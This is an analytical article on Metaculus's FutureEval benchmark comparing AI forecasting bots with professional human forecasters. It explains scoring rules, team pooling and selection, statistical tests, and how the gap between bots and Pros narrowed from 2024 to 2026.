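Metaculus compares the bot makers' survey answers with their bots' scores. In autumn 2025, 39 makers replied, 29 of whom had won prizes. In spring 2026, 58 replied, and Metaculus calculated correlations for the 42 whose bots had answered at least 100 scored questions. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
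|---|---|---|
| Using more research sources | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners | r = 0.34 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | r = 0.38 among winners | r = 0.02 |
| Capping forecasts | r = 0.48 among winners | r = −0.03 |
| Spending more hours on development | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 |
| Making more calls to language models | About 28 per question for winners, 7 for others | r = 0.20 |

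Capping and using base rates looked like two of the best practices in autumn, but by spring neither was associated with better results. Only looking up similar questions did reasonably well in both seasons. The two surveys are not exactly comparable, because the autumn figures for caps and base rates cover only prize winners, but the autumn results were still a poor guide to what would work in spring.

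In spring, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the strongest correlation with a bot's score (r = 0.42, p = 0.007). Nine of the ten highest-scoring makers who replied had used it. Using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had no relationship with the score. Makers who switch to a new model quickly probably also look after their bots most carefully, which may explain part of the correlation for GPT-5.4.

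Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two p-values should fall below 0.05 by luck alone, and four were that low. Metaculus adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the share of false alarms among the results called significant. The method multiplies the smallest p-value, which was the one for GPT-5.4, by the number of tests, and this raised it to 0.24. None of the 33 correlations was significant after the adjustment.

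This doesn't show that the practices are useless. With about 40 bots, a single correlation would have needed to be nearly 0.5 to survive, and few choices in a complicated program are likely to have such a large effect. The survey results are still useful for choosing what to test next. Metaculus advises bot makers to put more work into research than into reasoning and to add good web scraping (r = 0.33 in spring), which lets the bot read web pages directly. The builders in the interview study also saw research as a bottleneck, but all of them had won prizes, so their accounts can't show what separates good bots from bad ones. One of the study's three authors works for Metaculus.

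### Bugs and the cost of testing

Simple coding mistakes can lose a bot as many points as a clever method gains. Flatley-Feldman reported that nostreambot lost 80 points by confusing the units on one question and about 150 by missing ten questions. In spring, only 66 points separated ninth place from tenth. Metaculus says another bot maker lost roughly $500 in prize money because of a bug affecting a rare question format.

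Many of these bugs are hard to notice because a language model will give a plausible answer to almost any input. One builder's code sometimes inserted the wrong text into the prompt. The model still returned a forecast, probably a much worse one, but nothing looked broken. Another builder set up email alerts for failures and found that the bot sometimes submitted no forecast and reported no error.

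Testing would catch more of them, but it is expensive for hobbyists. One builder's bot costs about $1 per question, so a test on 100 questions costs about $100. Another builder's bot costs about three euros per question. Even a very successful bot wins only a few thousand dollars. Test results are also noisy. The builder who tests on 30 to 100 old questions still finds it hard to tell whether a change has helped, and another builder uses only 17.

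Most builders therefore judge a change by reading the bot's output, a method one of them called "vibes-based". They read a lot of it while building the bot and much less once it is running. They then look mostly at forecasts that seem odd, such as those far from the human consensus, and try to work out whether each one has a sound basis or is a mistake.

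## How forecasts are scored and combined into teams

Every score in FutureEval starts from the probability, p, that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus takes its natural logarithm:

log score = ln(p)

A forecaster who says 80% scores ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is ln(0.2) = −1.61, because the forecaster gave No a 20% chance. A perfect forecast scores zero. Because the score has no lower limit, Metaculus restricts yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

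On a multiple-choice question, p is the probability the forecaster gave to the option that occurred. Someone who gave a 50% chance to the correct option, that March 2026 would be the second- or third-warmest March on record, got the same score however they divided the other 50%.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A simpler rule would be to use the probability itself as the score, so that an 80% forecast earns 0.8 points if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to explain what is wrong with this. The chance that a fair die lands on six is about 17%, and these are the average scores for three possible forecasts:

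| Forecast for a six | Average score under the simpler rule | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

Under the simpler rule, a forecaster does better by saying 5% than by giving the true chance, and better still by saying 0%. Under the log score, the forecaster does best by giving the true chance.

This holds for any probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a chance q of happening and submits p. The score the forecaster should expect is:

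q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q. The expected score is therefore highest when the forecaster submits the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The Brier score is also proper, but it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with serious consequences, for which the difference between 1% and 0.1% can matter a great deal.

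### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

A forecaster can get good log scores just by answering easy questions. The peer score corrects for this by comparing forecasters who answered the same question:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of all the other forecasters)

Suppose three people forecast a question that resolves Yes:

| Forecaster | Probability of Yes | Log score | Peer score |
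|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | −0.22 | +49.0 |
| B | 60% | −0.51 | +5.9 |
| C | 40% | −0.92 | −54.9 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If the question had been easier and all three forecasters had raised their probability of Yes by the same factor, their peer scores would not have changed.

The Community Prediction has averaged a peer score of 14.8 against Metaculus's users and has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. The winner of the spring bot tournament averaged 18.9, but it was competing against other bots, so its higher score doesn't mean it forecasts better than the Community Prediction. A bot's peer score can also fall from one season to the next just because the other bots have improved.

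On ordinary questions, Metaculus averages a forecaster's peer score over the whole time the question is open, so a forecast that stands for a day counts 24 times as much as one that stands for an hour. FutureEval uses a spot peer score, which counts only the forecast in place at one moment, in this case when the question closes. Averaging over time would make little sense here, because the Pros have much longer to answer than the bots.

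The head-to-head score is a spot peer score with only two participants. The average of "all the other forecasters" is then just the opponent's log score, and the formula becomes:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

The score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bot team gives Yes a 70% chance and the Pro team gives it 80%. If the question resolves Yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80) = −13.4. If it resolves No, they score 100 × ln(0.30/0.20) = +40.5. The score for No is further from zero because the bots gave No 1.5 times the probability the Pros did, while the two teams' probabilities for Yes were proportionally much closer.

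The team whose forecasts are nearer the truth scores higher in the long run. If events like this one happen 80% of the time, the bots average 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5 = −2.6 points; at 70%, they average +2.8. The teams break even at about 75%. Neither team can gain by exaggerating, because its own forecast has no effect on the log score that Metaculus subtracts.

### How a few confident misses can decide an average

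The penalty for a confident miss is so heavy that some makers cap their bots' forecasts, and it can decide a whole season's average. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 points if it doesn't, so one miss can cancel the gains from hundreds of such increases.

The disagreements that Metaculus lists on the FutureEval home page show how large the scores can get. The bots gave an 80% chance that Elon Musk would not attend the 2025 Super Bowl, and the Pros gave 22%. By the head-to-head formula, the bots score 100 × ln(0.80/0.22) = +129 points. On whether a Metaculus bot would reach a contest's top 100, the bots gave 81% and the Pros gave 0.7%, so the bots score +475. In a set of 100 questions, that result would move the average by almost 5 points.

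In spring, the Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the shared questions, but its average lead was only 1.25 points. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This could happen if the Pros were usually a little more confident than the bots. In the example with 80% and 70%, the Pros often win by a little and occasionally lose by more. Other patterns of forecasts could produce the same result.

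The summer gap was even smaller, averaging 0.26 points over about 100 questions, or 26 points in total. If one question on which the Pros forecast 80% and the bots 70% had resolved No instead of Yes, the total would have shifted by 54 points and the bot team would have finished ahead.

### Scoring numeric forecasts

On a numeric question, Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual outcome.

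Suppose the range for April's gasoline price runs from $3 to $6. One forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly between $4.00 and $4.20, and another spreads 80% evenly between $3.90 and $4.30. Each spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the rest of the range. The actual price, $4.103, is inside both bands. The narrower forecast has twice the probability density there, so it scores 100 × ln(2) = 69 points more before any rescaling. If the price had been $4.25, the narrower forecast would have had only 1/28 of the wider one's density and scored 333 points less.

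Metaculus appears to halve these numbers, probably to stop numeric questions from dominating the averages. It keeps the height of a forecast curve between 0.01 and about 35, where a completely flat forecast has a height of about 1. By the yes/no formula, the largest possible difference between two forecasters would therefore be 100 × ln(35/0.01) = 816 points, but Metaculus gives the maximum peer score on numeric questions as 408. After halving, the narrower gasoline forecast gains 35 points or loses 167.

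Metaculus adds a thin, flat layer to every curve, which sets the minimum height. A forecaster who put no probability near the outcome therefore gets a very bad but finite score. On a discrete question, the minimum probability for each outcome is 0.01 divided by the number of outcomes within the range. The Airbus question has 151 such outcomes, so the minimum for each is about 0.007%.

If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like an answer to a yes/no question. For a gasoline price above $6, the score depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to "above $6", so someone who expected $6.05 gets no more credit than someone who expected $9.

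Bots did not have to produce such curves in the first season, because Metaculus turned numeric questions into yes/no ones, such as whether US GDP would exceed 2%. It wanted to test the bots' reasoning, not their ability to use a complicated programming interface. Numeric and multiple-choice questions first appeared in the first quarter of 2025, according to Wilson and Bash's Metaculus report on that season, so the 2024 scores are based only on yes/no questions.

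### What an average score means

Dividing an average head-to-head score by 100 and reversing the logarithm gives a ratio of probabilities. For the summer score, the ratio is e^(−0.0026) = 0.9974, so the bot team gave the actual outcomes about 0.3% less probability than the Pro team did.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with the Pros | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 60% |
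|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | 59.8% |

These figures are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the ratios for all n questions and taking the nth root. If the bots give the outcome twice as much probability as the Pros on one question and half as much on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 and the average score is zero. The average score can therefore be close to zero even when the bots and Pros disagree widely on individual questions.

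The conversion is exact for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. It is approximate for a season that includes numeric questions, because Metaculus scores those by comparing the heights of curves and probably halves the resulting scores.

### Pooling the forecasts of a team

Metaculus combines the bots' forecasts by the same rules as the Pros'. On a yes/no question, it takes the median, which for ten forecasts is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth highest. Suppose nine bots give probabilities between 60% and 80%, and the tenth misreads the question and says 5%. The median might be 69%, while the mean would be about 63%. The median limits the damage from one absurd forecast, but it also loses the benefit when the outlier is the only bot to have found important news.

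For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus uses a normalised median. It takes the median for each option and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If the medians for three options are 50%, 30% and 10%, they add up to 90%. Dividing each by 0.9 gives 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%.

Numeric forecasts are probability curves, and Metaculus combines them by averaging their heights at every point, which produces a mixture of distributions. If half the team expects gasoline to cost about $4.00 and the other half expects about $4.40, the mixture has two peaks, with little probability at $4.20 unless some members thought that price likely. Disagreement within the team widens the pooled forecast, which makes a very bad miss less likely.

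Averaging probabilities also guarantees a log score at least as good as the average of the members' log scores, because the logarithm falls more steeply as the probability gets smaller. For example, if two forecasters gave the actual outcome 90% and 30%, their log scores average −0.65, but the average of their probabilities is 60%, which scores −0.51. The median can score worse than the members do on average, as it would if three forecasters gave the outcome 10%, 10% and 90%.

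Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros in spring. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the shared questions, the ten Pros averaged 22.6 points. Six members of the bot team reached the top 20, averaging 18.0, and the other four finished lower. The typical Pro was therefore several points ahead of the typical member of the bot team, but the Pro team was only 1.25 points ahead of the bot team. One likely reason is that the Pros had already shared much of what they knew in their discussions, so combining their forecasts added less.

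### How Metaculus chooses the ten bots

In spring, Metaculus chose the bot team using only the questions that the Pros did not answer. It could score 198 of these. It added up each bot's spot peer scores on those questions and put the ten bots with the highest totals on the team. It then compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions.

Using the 99 shared questions both to choose the bot team and to compare it with the Pros would have made the bots look better than they were. With 173 bots in the tournament, some would do well on any 99 questions by luck. The team would include some of these lucky bots, and their luck would raise its score in the comparison.

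To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose all 173 bots were equally good and luck moved each bot's average on the shared questions up or down by about 3.5 points. Metaculus's confidence intervals for individual bots suggest roughly that amount. The ten luckiest bots would then score about 7 points above their true average. The real bias would be smaller, because much of the difference between bots is skill, but even a small fraction of those 7 points would be larger than the summer gap.

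The choice of questions changed the spring team. The bots cassi and jonahSingerbot came sixth and tenth in the full tournament, helped by strong results on the shared questions. On the bot-only questions they missed the top ten, and laertes and nostreambot took their places. Neither replacement reached the top 20 in the individual ranking on the shared questions.

Metaculus also selects the Pros by their past records on other questions, but it does so before the season and can identify the best bots only afterwards. Somebody who wanted a forecast in January could not have known which ten bots to pool. The bot team's score shows how well the best bots can do once about 200 results are available for choosing them.

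Metaculus ranks bots by their total scores because a high average on a few questions may be luck. An unanswered question adds nothing to the total. In spring, the bot futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five but answered only 51 questions and came 41st. Metaculus's tournament rules also make prizes proportional to the square of the total score. GreeneiBot2's total was 45% higher than the tenth-placed bot's, so it would earn about twice as much. Squaring gives bot makers another reason to answer every question. It also slightly favours risky forecasts, although Metaculus considers the effect negligible when a tournament has enough independent questions.

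Some of the bot-only questions were closely related, so one surprise could affect several of them. Metaculus gave some of these less weight. When it repeated the ranking without weights, the same ten bots made the team.

In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the Pros with a bot "team" that had only one member. It switched to its current, simpler selection method in the first quarter of 2025.

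### Why larger teams of bots do worse

Metaculus also tested teams of other sizes in spring, choosing them in the same way. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team of four had the best result, but the differences among these teams were too small to rank them. Scores got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50 bots.

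The pattern was the same in summer. A team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, meaning the larger team gave the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

The most obvious explanation is that the added bots are less skilled, and Metaculus suggests that the gains from adding bots disappear as weaker ones join. Using the median makes this worse because it follows the majority. Suppose ten good bots find a news report and forecast 90%, while the other 264 miss it and forecast 50%. The team's median forecast is then 50%. If the event happens, the large team scores 59 points less than the ten good bots would have on their own.

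Shared errors probably matter too. Many bots use the same few language models and search services, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and pooling cannot remove a mistake that every member makes. A simple model shows what to expect. If n equally good bots have errors of variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two bots' errors, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

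The first term, σ²ρ, is the error the bots share, and it stays the same however many bots join. The rest of the error shrinks as the team grows. A team of two bots removes half of it, a team of four removes three quarters, and a team of ten removes 90%. Adding the other 264 bots could have removed only the remaining 10%, even if they had been as good as the top ten. Even a modest drop in skill would therefore make a larger team worse.

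This model describes averages, while Metaculus mostly uses medians. The team scores alone don't show how much of the decline comes from weaker bots and how much from shared errors. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another, instead of adding more bots from the top of the ranking. A bot that is excellent on one subject and poor on the rest would never qualify for the current team, but it might improve the team's forecasts on that subject.

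## The summer 2026 scores and what the statistical test shows

Wilson notes that the bot team's summer score of −0.26 is small relative to the variation between questions. The two-sided p-value is 0.935. The Pros did better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten when Metaculus ranked every Pro and bot on one leaderboard.

### How the t-test works

A t-test compares an average with the amount of luck that could be in it. Metaculus used one in spring, and the summer p-value presumably comes from the same procedure:

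1. Calculate the bot team's head-to-head score on each shared question.
2. Take the average of these scores, which was −0.26 in summer.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores on single questions lie from the average.
4. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. This gives the standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary if Metaculus repeated the season with new questions of the same kind.
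5. Divide the average by the standard error to get t.
6. Work out how often t would be at least that far from zero if the two teams were equally accurate. This is the p-value.

Because the test works on the difference between the teams, the difficulty of each question largely cancels out.

The standard error and standard deviation can be calculated from the average and the p-value. With about 100 shared questions, the usual number, a p-value of 0.935 corresponds to a t of about 0.082, ignoring the sign. The standard error is then about 0.26/0.082 = 3.2 points, and the standard deviation about 3.2 × √100 = 32 points. Because the published figures are rounded, the standard error could be anywhere from 3.1 to 3.3. Wilson's p-value for the change since spring, 0.784, separately gives a standard error of about 3.1.

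With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.98 standard errors on each side of the average, so the summer interval runs from about −6.6 to +6.1.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team's average score | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Standard deviation across questions | 18 (derived) | 32 (derived) |
| Standard error | 1.8 (derived) | 3.2 (derived) |
| 95% confidence interval | −4.87 to 2.37 | −6.6 to 6.1 (derived) |
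| One-sided p-value | 0.247 | 0.47 (derived) |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.49 (derived) | 0.935 |

Metaculus published a one-sided p-value for spring and a two-sided one for summer, which makes the two seasons look more different than they were. A one-sided test counts only chance results in which the Pros lead by at least as much as they actually did. A two-sided test also counts equally large leads for the bots, which doubles the p-value. Both seasons' p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05 on either test.

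### What the summer interval leaves open

The summer gap was smaller than the spring gap, but Metaculus measured it less precisely. The summer interval is almost 13 points wide, compared with about 7 in spring.

If the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots would have given it about 56% at the lower end of the interval and about 64% at the upper end. A 6-point difference in score equals about seven months of progress at the 0.9 points a month that Metaculus estimated for frontier models. The summer data are compatible with a true lead of that size for either team, but they fit poorly with a Pro lead as large as those of 2024 and 2025, the smallest of which was 8.9 points.

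The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The t-test treats both teams as fixed, so it doesn't account for which ten Pros Metaculus recruited. A different ten might have scored several points higher or lower.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. In spring, the shared questions all had full weight, unlike the bot-only ones. If several summer questions depended on the same war or central bank decision, one surprise could have affected them all. The season would then provide less information than 100 independent questions, so the interval should be wider.

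### Why a few questions can dominate the result

The standard deviation rose from 18 points in spring to about 32 in summer. A score of 18 means one team gave the outcome about 1.2 times as much probability as the other, such as 60% against 50%. A score of 32 means about 1.4 times as much, such as 69% against 50%.

The two teams may have disagreed more on most of the summer questions, or a single extreme question could explain the whole increase. If the other 99 scores were as spread out as spring's, one score of about +260 or −260 would raise the standard deviation to 32. Scores nearly that large do occur. The formula gives the bots +234 on the question about China's youth unemployment rate, where they gave 62% to the outcome and the Pros gave 6%.

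A 260-point question would move the season's average by 2.6 points, ten times the final gap. The Pros would have led by about 2.9 points on the remaining questions if it favoured the bots, and the bots by about 2.4 if it favoured the Pros. The summer result could also contain several large scores that cancelled out by chance.

Extreme scores also make the t-test less reliable. The test requires the average score to follow roughly a bell curve across different sets of questions. With 100 questions it usually does, even if the individual scores don't, but one or two enormous scores can prevent this. In spring, for example, the scores on a smaller group of 21 numeric questions failed a Shapiro test, a standard check for a bell curve, so Metaculus did not calculate a confidence interval for them.

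### Results by question type

How the bots compare with the Pros can also depend on the mix of questions. In spring, the bots did worse on two of the three question types and better on the third.

| Question type, spring 2026 | Questions | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 63 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric, continuous format | 21 | +3.47 |

At those averages, the bots would have finished about half a point ahead if the season had had equal numbers of yes/no and continuous numeric questions. Bots may well be better at numeric questions because they can calculate a curve from past figures instead of shaping it by hand.

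The samples are very small, though, and Wilson advises readers not to put much weight on these differences. The nine multiple-choice scores add up to about −45. If the bots gave the right option 50% on one question and the Pros gave it 80%, that question alone would lower the bots' total by 47 points. Still, multiple choice was also the bots' worst question type in the first two quarters of 2025, so the weakness may be real.

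Splitting the summer questions this way would make the figures even less precise. With a standard deviation of 32 points, the standard error is about 4 points for an average over 63 questions and about 11 for an average over nine. To rule out luck, a question type would need a gap of roughly 8 points with 63 questions and well over 20 with nine.

### How many questions a clear answer would need

The power of a test is the chance that it will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers often plan for 80% power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions required is approximately:

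n = 7.85 × (standard deviation / true gap)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the 80% chance of passing it. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

| True gap between the teams | Questions needed at summer's spread | Questions needed at spring's spread |
|---|---|---|
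| 10 points | 80 | 30 |
| 5 points | 320 | 100 |
| 3 points | 880 | 290 |
| 1 point | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 0.26 points | 117,000 | 38,000 |

If the spread stayed the same as in summer, confirming a true gap of 0.26 points would take more than 1,000 seasons of 100 questions each, or almost 400 years at Metaculus's rate of three seasons a year. A gap that small would make no practical difference to anyone who uses the forecasts.

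The summer test was too weak to reliably detect a gap of 3 to 5 points, though a gap that size would matter. If the Pros had truly been 5 points better, the test had about a 35% chance of producing a significant result. For a true 3-point lead, the chance was about 16%. The lead would have had to be about 9 points for that chance to reach 80%. The test was therefore well suited to detecting a lead as large as the Pros' 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

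The test could detect smaller gaps if the Pros answered more questions. If they had forecast 400 in summer, the standard error would have fallen to about 1.6 points, and the test could have detected a gap of 4.5 points with 80% power. The ten Pros would have had to do four times as much work.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A non-significant result can come from two teams that are equally good or from a test with too few questions to detect a difference. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, FutureEval's bots scored −8.9, with a confidence interval from −18.8 to 1.0. The interval included zero, so the 9-point deficit was not significant, but few people would call the two teams equal on that result.

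Writers on AI forecasting sometimes blur this distinction. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents have probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, "in the sense that they are statistically indistinguishable". De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bots Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut were on FutureEval's spring bot team. Under that definition of parity, FutureEval's bots would have reached parity with the Pros in late 2024 and lost it in early 2025, when they scored −17.7. The definition would also make parity easier to reach on a benchmark with fewer questions.

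Showing that two teams are about equal requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the researchers should choose a margin, which is the largest gap they would regard as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the bots are worse than the Pros by more than the margin and one to rule out that they are better by more than the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the true gap is within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the entire 90% confidence interval for the gap is within the margin.

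Suppose the margin is 5 points, so that bots at 57% would count as equal to Pros at 60%. These are the derived results for the two seasons:

| | 90% confidence interval | Entirely within 5 points of zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | −4.3 to 1.8 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −5.5 to 5.0 | No |

The spring results are therefore better evidence that the teams were roughly equal, even though the measured gap was almost five times as large as summer's. The summer results narrowly fail the test but would pass with a margin of 6 points. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance for either season, so these results are only illustrative, and someone who picked the margin after seeing the scores could get either answer.

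A stricter standard would require far more data. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 3 points, we would need about 960 questions, assuming the teams are equal and the scores remain as spread out as in summer. To show that it is below 1 point, we would need about 8,700.

Someone considering replacing human forecasters with bots may only need to know that the bots aren't much worse. The first of the two tests, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, is enough for that. On the summer figures, it rules out a bot deficit of more than about 5.5 points at the 5% level. A newsletter could probably accept a deficit of that size in return for cheap forecasts on hundreds of subjects, but an insurer pricing one very large risk might not.

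### The ranking of individual forecasters

The best bot came fifth on the summer individual leaderboard, which covers only the shared questions. Four bots reached the top ten, so four of the ten Pros must have finished below tenth place.

The Pros did better in spring, when they took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2 came tenth and Preseen-Atlas 11th, just ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. Metaculus identified the Pros only by letters.

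| Spring rank | Competitor | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro A | 25.3 | 18.9 to 31.7 | 99 |
| 9 | Pro I | 20.6 | 13.6 to 27.6 | 98 |
| 10 | GreeneiBot2 | 20.5 | 14.4 to 26.5 | 94 |
| 11 | Preseen-Atlas | 19.3 | 10.2 to 28.4 | 97 |
| 12 | Pro J | 18.6 | 10.5 to 26.6 | 99 |
| 15 | Preseen-Chestnut | 23.2 | 11.2 to 35.1 | 71 |

Less than two points separated ninth place from 11th, while each competitor's interval was at least 12 points wide. The order also depends on ranking by total score. Preseen-Chestnut came 15th because it missed 28 questions, but it had a higher average score than six Pros. The summer headline was that four of ten Pros beat every bot. By average score, at most four would have done so in spring, so the summer result may not be much of a change.

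The luckiest bot is likely to gain more from luck than the luckiest Pro, because there are so many more bots. If everyone were equally good and luck moved each competitor's average up or down by about 3.5 points, as in the earlier example about choosing the bot team, the luckiest of ten Pros would typically finish about 5 points above their true level, and the luckiest of 274 bots about 10 points above. Most bots are too weak to reach the top ten even with good luck. But the field grew by 101 bots between spring and summer, and some of the newcomers may have been strong enough to get there with good luck. This could explain part of the Pros' drop from nine places to six.

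Even so, the Pros are clearly better than the typical bot. If all 284 competitors had equal skill and independent scores, Pros would take all of the top four places less than one time in a million. The evidence that Pros are better than the best bots is much weaker. If ten Pros competed against ten equally good bots, Pros would take at least six of the top ten places about a third of the time, and all of the top four about 4% of the time.

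Those last two figures still understate the chance that the Pros' success was luck. The Pros discuss every question, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. When their shared view turns out well, several Pros move up the ranking at once.

De Neufville's essay gives another example of how much individual rankings can vary. On 20 August 2026, the bot laertes was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest on the public site for people and bots, with 661 points to the second-placed competitor's 621. It had not reached the top 20 on FutureEval's shared questions in spring. Its maker may have improved it in the meantime, and the two contests used different questions.

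### How Pros can lead individually while the teams are level

The error model from the previous section shows how pooling could produce the summer pattern. Suppose each Pro's errors have a variance of 1.0, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two Pros because they share their research. The pooled forecast of ten Pros then has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 0.82. Suppose each bot's errors have a variance of 1.3, but the correlation between any two bots is only 0.6. The pooled forecast of ten bots then has an error variance of 1.3 × (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 0.83. In this example, the two pooled forecasts are about equally accurate even though every Pro is more accurate than every bot.

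These correlations are invented, and the bots' real correlation could be higher. But pooling helped the bots in spring, when small teams of bots did better against the Pros than the best single bot did.

The individual ranking is useful to someone who can hire only one forecaster or run one bot, although it would be hard to know beforehand which Pro will finish in the top four. Organisations that can pool ten forecasts would find the team score more relevant. Wilson considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals raises the chance that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

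### Whether the Pros "beat" the bots

The titles of Metaculus's spring and summer reports both contain the phrase "Pros Beat Bots". The phrase is accurate about who won, but the Pros' summer lead was so narrow that it could easily be luck, and it is almost no evidence that they forecast better. After seeing the summer data, someone with no prior opinion should think there is about a 53% chance that the Pros are the better team.

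The Pro team's record is some reason for a higher estimate. Metaculus noted in *AI Forecasting in 2026* that the team had won every comparison to date, and the summer result made it six out of six. However, the first four wins came against much weaker bots, so they are poor evidence about how the team compares with current ones.

The spring results include stronger evidence for the Pros, who outscored the bots on 64% of the shared questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time (derived p = 0.009). So the Pros probably won more often for reasons other than luck. But greater confidence alone can produce many small wins, so the average score, which includes the penalty for bad misses, is the better measure of accuracy.

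The two teams were probably within about 6 points of each other, but the summer's roughly 100 questions were too few to show which was better. Calling the teams "indistinguishable" is therefore more accurate than saying one "beat" the other, as long as readers don't take it to mean "equally good".

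## How the gap has changed since 2024

The Pro team led by 9 to 20 points per question in 2024 and 2025, but by about one point or less in 2026. In this table, Q3 2024 means the third quarter of 2024, and all p-values are two-sided. Metaculus published one-sided p-values for Q2 2025 and spring 2026, so those are doubled here.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Shared questions | p-value |
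|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 113 (weighted) | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 96 (weighted) | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 96 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 93 | 0.00002 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 (derived) | About 100 | 0.935 |

The Pros won significantly in Q3 2024, Q1 2025 and Q2 2025. The gap has since narrowed in both the team scores and the individual rankings. All ten Pros finished above every bot in both 2025 comparisons, but they took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in summer.

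Autumn 2025 is missing because Metaculus has not published a Pro comparison for it, and it gives no reason. Perhaps it compared the bots only with its ordinary users that season. Its December 2025 announcement, *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, described a plan for such a comparison, but that plan also covered spring, when the Pros did take part. The gap closed at some point between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, and without the autumn results nobody can say whether it closed gradually or suddenly.

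### Testing the two most recent changes

To test whether the gap changed between two seasons, we can divide the change by its standard error. Each season used different questions, so the errors are roughly independent. The standard error of the change is then the square root of the sum of the two seasons' squared standard errors.

| | Q2 2025 to spring 2026 | Spring to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
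| Change in the bot team's score | +18.78 | +0.99 |
| Standard errors of the two seasons | 4.34 and 1.82 | 1.82 and 3.2 |
| Standard error of the change | √(4.34² + 1.82²) = 4.7 | √(1.82² + 3.2²) = 3.7 |
| Change divided by its standard error | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Two-sided p-value | About 0.0001 | 0.79 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change | 9.5 to 28.1 | −6.3 to 8.3 |

The first change is far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were asked, but the second could easily be due to chance. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the second change, which matches this calculation apart from rounding. The data are consistent with anything from the bots gaining 8 points on the Pros between spring and summer to losing 6.

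The 18.78 points probably overstate the improvement, though, because Q2 2025 was the bots' worst season. In its report on that quarter, Metaculus noted that the bots' true score might have been about −15 all along. The first four seasons' scores fit this well. Their average, weighted by precision, is −14.9, with a standard error of 2.5, and they differ from one another no more than we would expect by chance (p = 0.31).

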